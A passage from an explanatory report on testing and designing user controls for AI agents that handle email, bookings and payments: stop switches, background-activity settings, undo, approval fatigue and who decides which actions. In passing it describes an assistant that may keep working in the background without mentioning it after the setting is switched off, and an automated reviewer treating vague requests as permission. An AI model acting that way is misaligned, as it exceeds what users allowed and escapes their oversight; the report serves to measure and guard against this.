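A failure rate slightly below 5% is therefore still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 attempts without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Software can run thousands of attempts cheaply, so people are needed only for the part of the test that depends on them.

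The evaluator must also test the stop in conditions where it might fail. These should include a payment in progress, a locked phone, a weak connection, running sub-agents, and an account with years of email. The large account matters because Summer Yue saw no sign of trouble when she tested her assistant on a small inbox.

### Checking switches and undoing actions

The memory test that compares two accounts needs many questions. If the rates of correct answers are 12% and 2%, 50 questions per account would produce six correct answers and one, a difference that could be due to chance. With 200 questions per account, the counts would be 24 and four, and the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 5 points.

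Background activity needs a different check, because an assistant may keep working without mentioning it. The evaluator can put a link to a private web page in the test inbox, switch off background research, and watch the page's visitor log. If the assistant opens the link overnight, the setting hasn't stopped its background activity. An empty log is weaker evidence that the setting works, since the assistant may have read the email without following the link.

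To test undo, the evaluator has the assistant take each action, waits, and asks an ordinary user to reverse it. The wait should be about as long as people would take to notice the problem. If users restore 19 of 20 deleted emails after an hour but only two of 20 after six weeks, the one-hour result would greatly overstate how well undo works for someone who checks an archive twice a year. The score for a payment should be the amount returned after fees. For a message, the evaluator should record what the recipient had already seen, even if the assistant deleted its own copy.

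### Testing again after weeks of use

People may be most careful on their first day with an assistant, so the evaluator should repeat the test after several weeks of normal use. Giving everyone a planted mistake at the beginning would bias the later result, because those who catch it may become more suspicious. The evaluator could instead randomly assign people to receive their first planted mistake in week 1 or week 6, with about 93 people in each group.

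The later result has to include people who have switched the control off. Suppose that by then 40% of users have chosen "Always allow", so the assistant never asks them for approval. If 60% of the remaining users catch the mistake, the rate for all users is 0.6 × 60% = 36%. A company that reports only the 60% leaves out the people with the least protection.

An assistant needs retesting after major updates. An evaluator can rerun the automated stop and memory tests after each one, and repeat the slower tests with people when the approval screen or default settings change.

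### Measures that mislead

Satisfaction ratings cost companies less to collect than any of this, but they can miss safety problems. People can enjoy using an assistant because it never interrupts them, and a leak they haven't discovered won't affect their ratings. Ratings are still useful for predicting whether people will keep a control switched on.

Confidence is also a poor guide to whether someone has caught a defect, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were about equally confident whether they had fixed a hidden defect or missed it.

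The number of controls is misleading because a company can split one memory switch into five and report four more controls. Users may then have more trouble finding the right one. Counting is useful only for spotting gaps, such as an assistant with no way to cancel scheduled tasks.

### Dividing up the decisions

The test results can help decide which actions need the user's approval. Suppose that 1% of actions are bad, people stop 60% of those and wrongly refuse 6% of good ones, a good action is worth $10, and reading a request costs 50 cents' worth of attention. The earlier condition for a worthwhile veto then becomes

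0.01 × 0.60 × L > 0.99 × 0.06 × $10 + $0.50

L > about $182

Asking is worthwhile for the non-refundable room and the email, but not for the refundable room or the calendar entry. If detection falls to 30% after six weeks, the threshold for asking rises to about $365, and the non-refundable room falls below it. The booking is still as risky as before, so the traveller needs protection that doesn't depend on the user's attention, such as a default that allows only refundable rooms.

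A reasonable division for the trip might look like this:

| Who decides | Actions |
|---|---|
| The user, each time | Large payments that nobody can reverse, messages that reveal something personal or make a commitment |
| A default that forbids the action until the user lifts it | Reading bank transactions, posting publicly, deleting anything permanently |
| An automated reviewer | Calendar entries, searches, refundable bookings under a spending cap |
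| The provider, with no user setting | Keeping the stop outside the model's control, limiting bulk deletion, blocking the release of passwords |

The user should make the decisions that depend on something only the user knows, such as whether an early flight is worth the saving. Kochar and colleagues let users sort actions into tiers by sensitivity, consequence and reversibility. They also want the agent to ask about everything the user hasn't sorted, which would use up the attention the user needs for large payments. Their rule that the agent shouldn't act if the user doesn't answer is easier to accept, at least for actions that are hard to undo. If a traveller is asleep when the agent asks about booking a non-refundable room, the agent shouldn't treat the lack of a reply as agreement.

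Forbidding an action by default works best when ordinary tasks seldom need it and a mistake could do serious harm. The default protects people who never open the settings, and users who need the action can allow it.

An automated reviewer suits frequent actions that risk only small or reversible losses, where a person would soon stop reading. Published tests also suggest that it blocks far fewer good actions than people do. But it can wrongly treat a vague request as permission, so it should pass doubtful, high-stakes cases to the user. Ordinary software is better for simple comparisons, such as checking the hotel dates against the invitation, because it is cheaper and more predictable.

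The provider has to handle safeguards that must work faster than a person can react, and those that protect people who have no access to the settings. But providers also have their own interests. A company that earns commission on hotel bookings has a reason to let them through without asking the user for approval, a kind of self-dealing that the AI AGENT Act would prohibit. The list of limits that users can't change should therefore be short and public, and outsiders should be able to test those limits.

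Users will want to move actions from one row to another. A tighter limit can take effect immediately, but a looser one should cover a particular task and expire when that task ends, so that permission to buy a non-refundable room for the June conference doesn't still apply in December.
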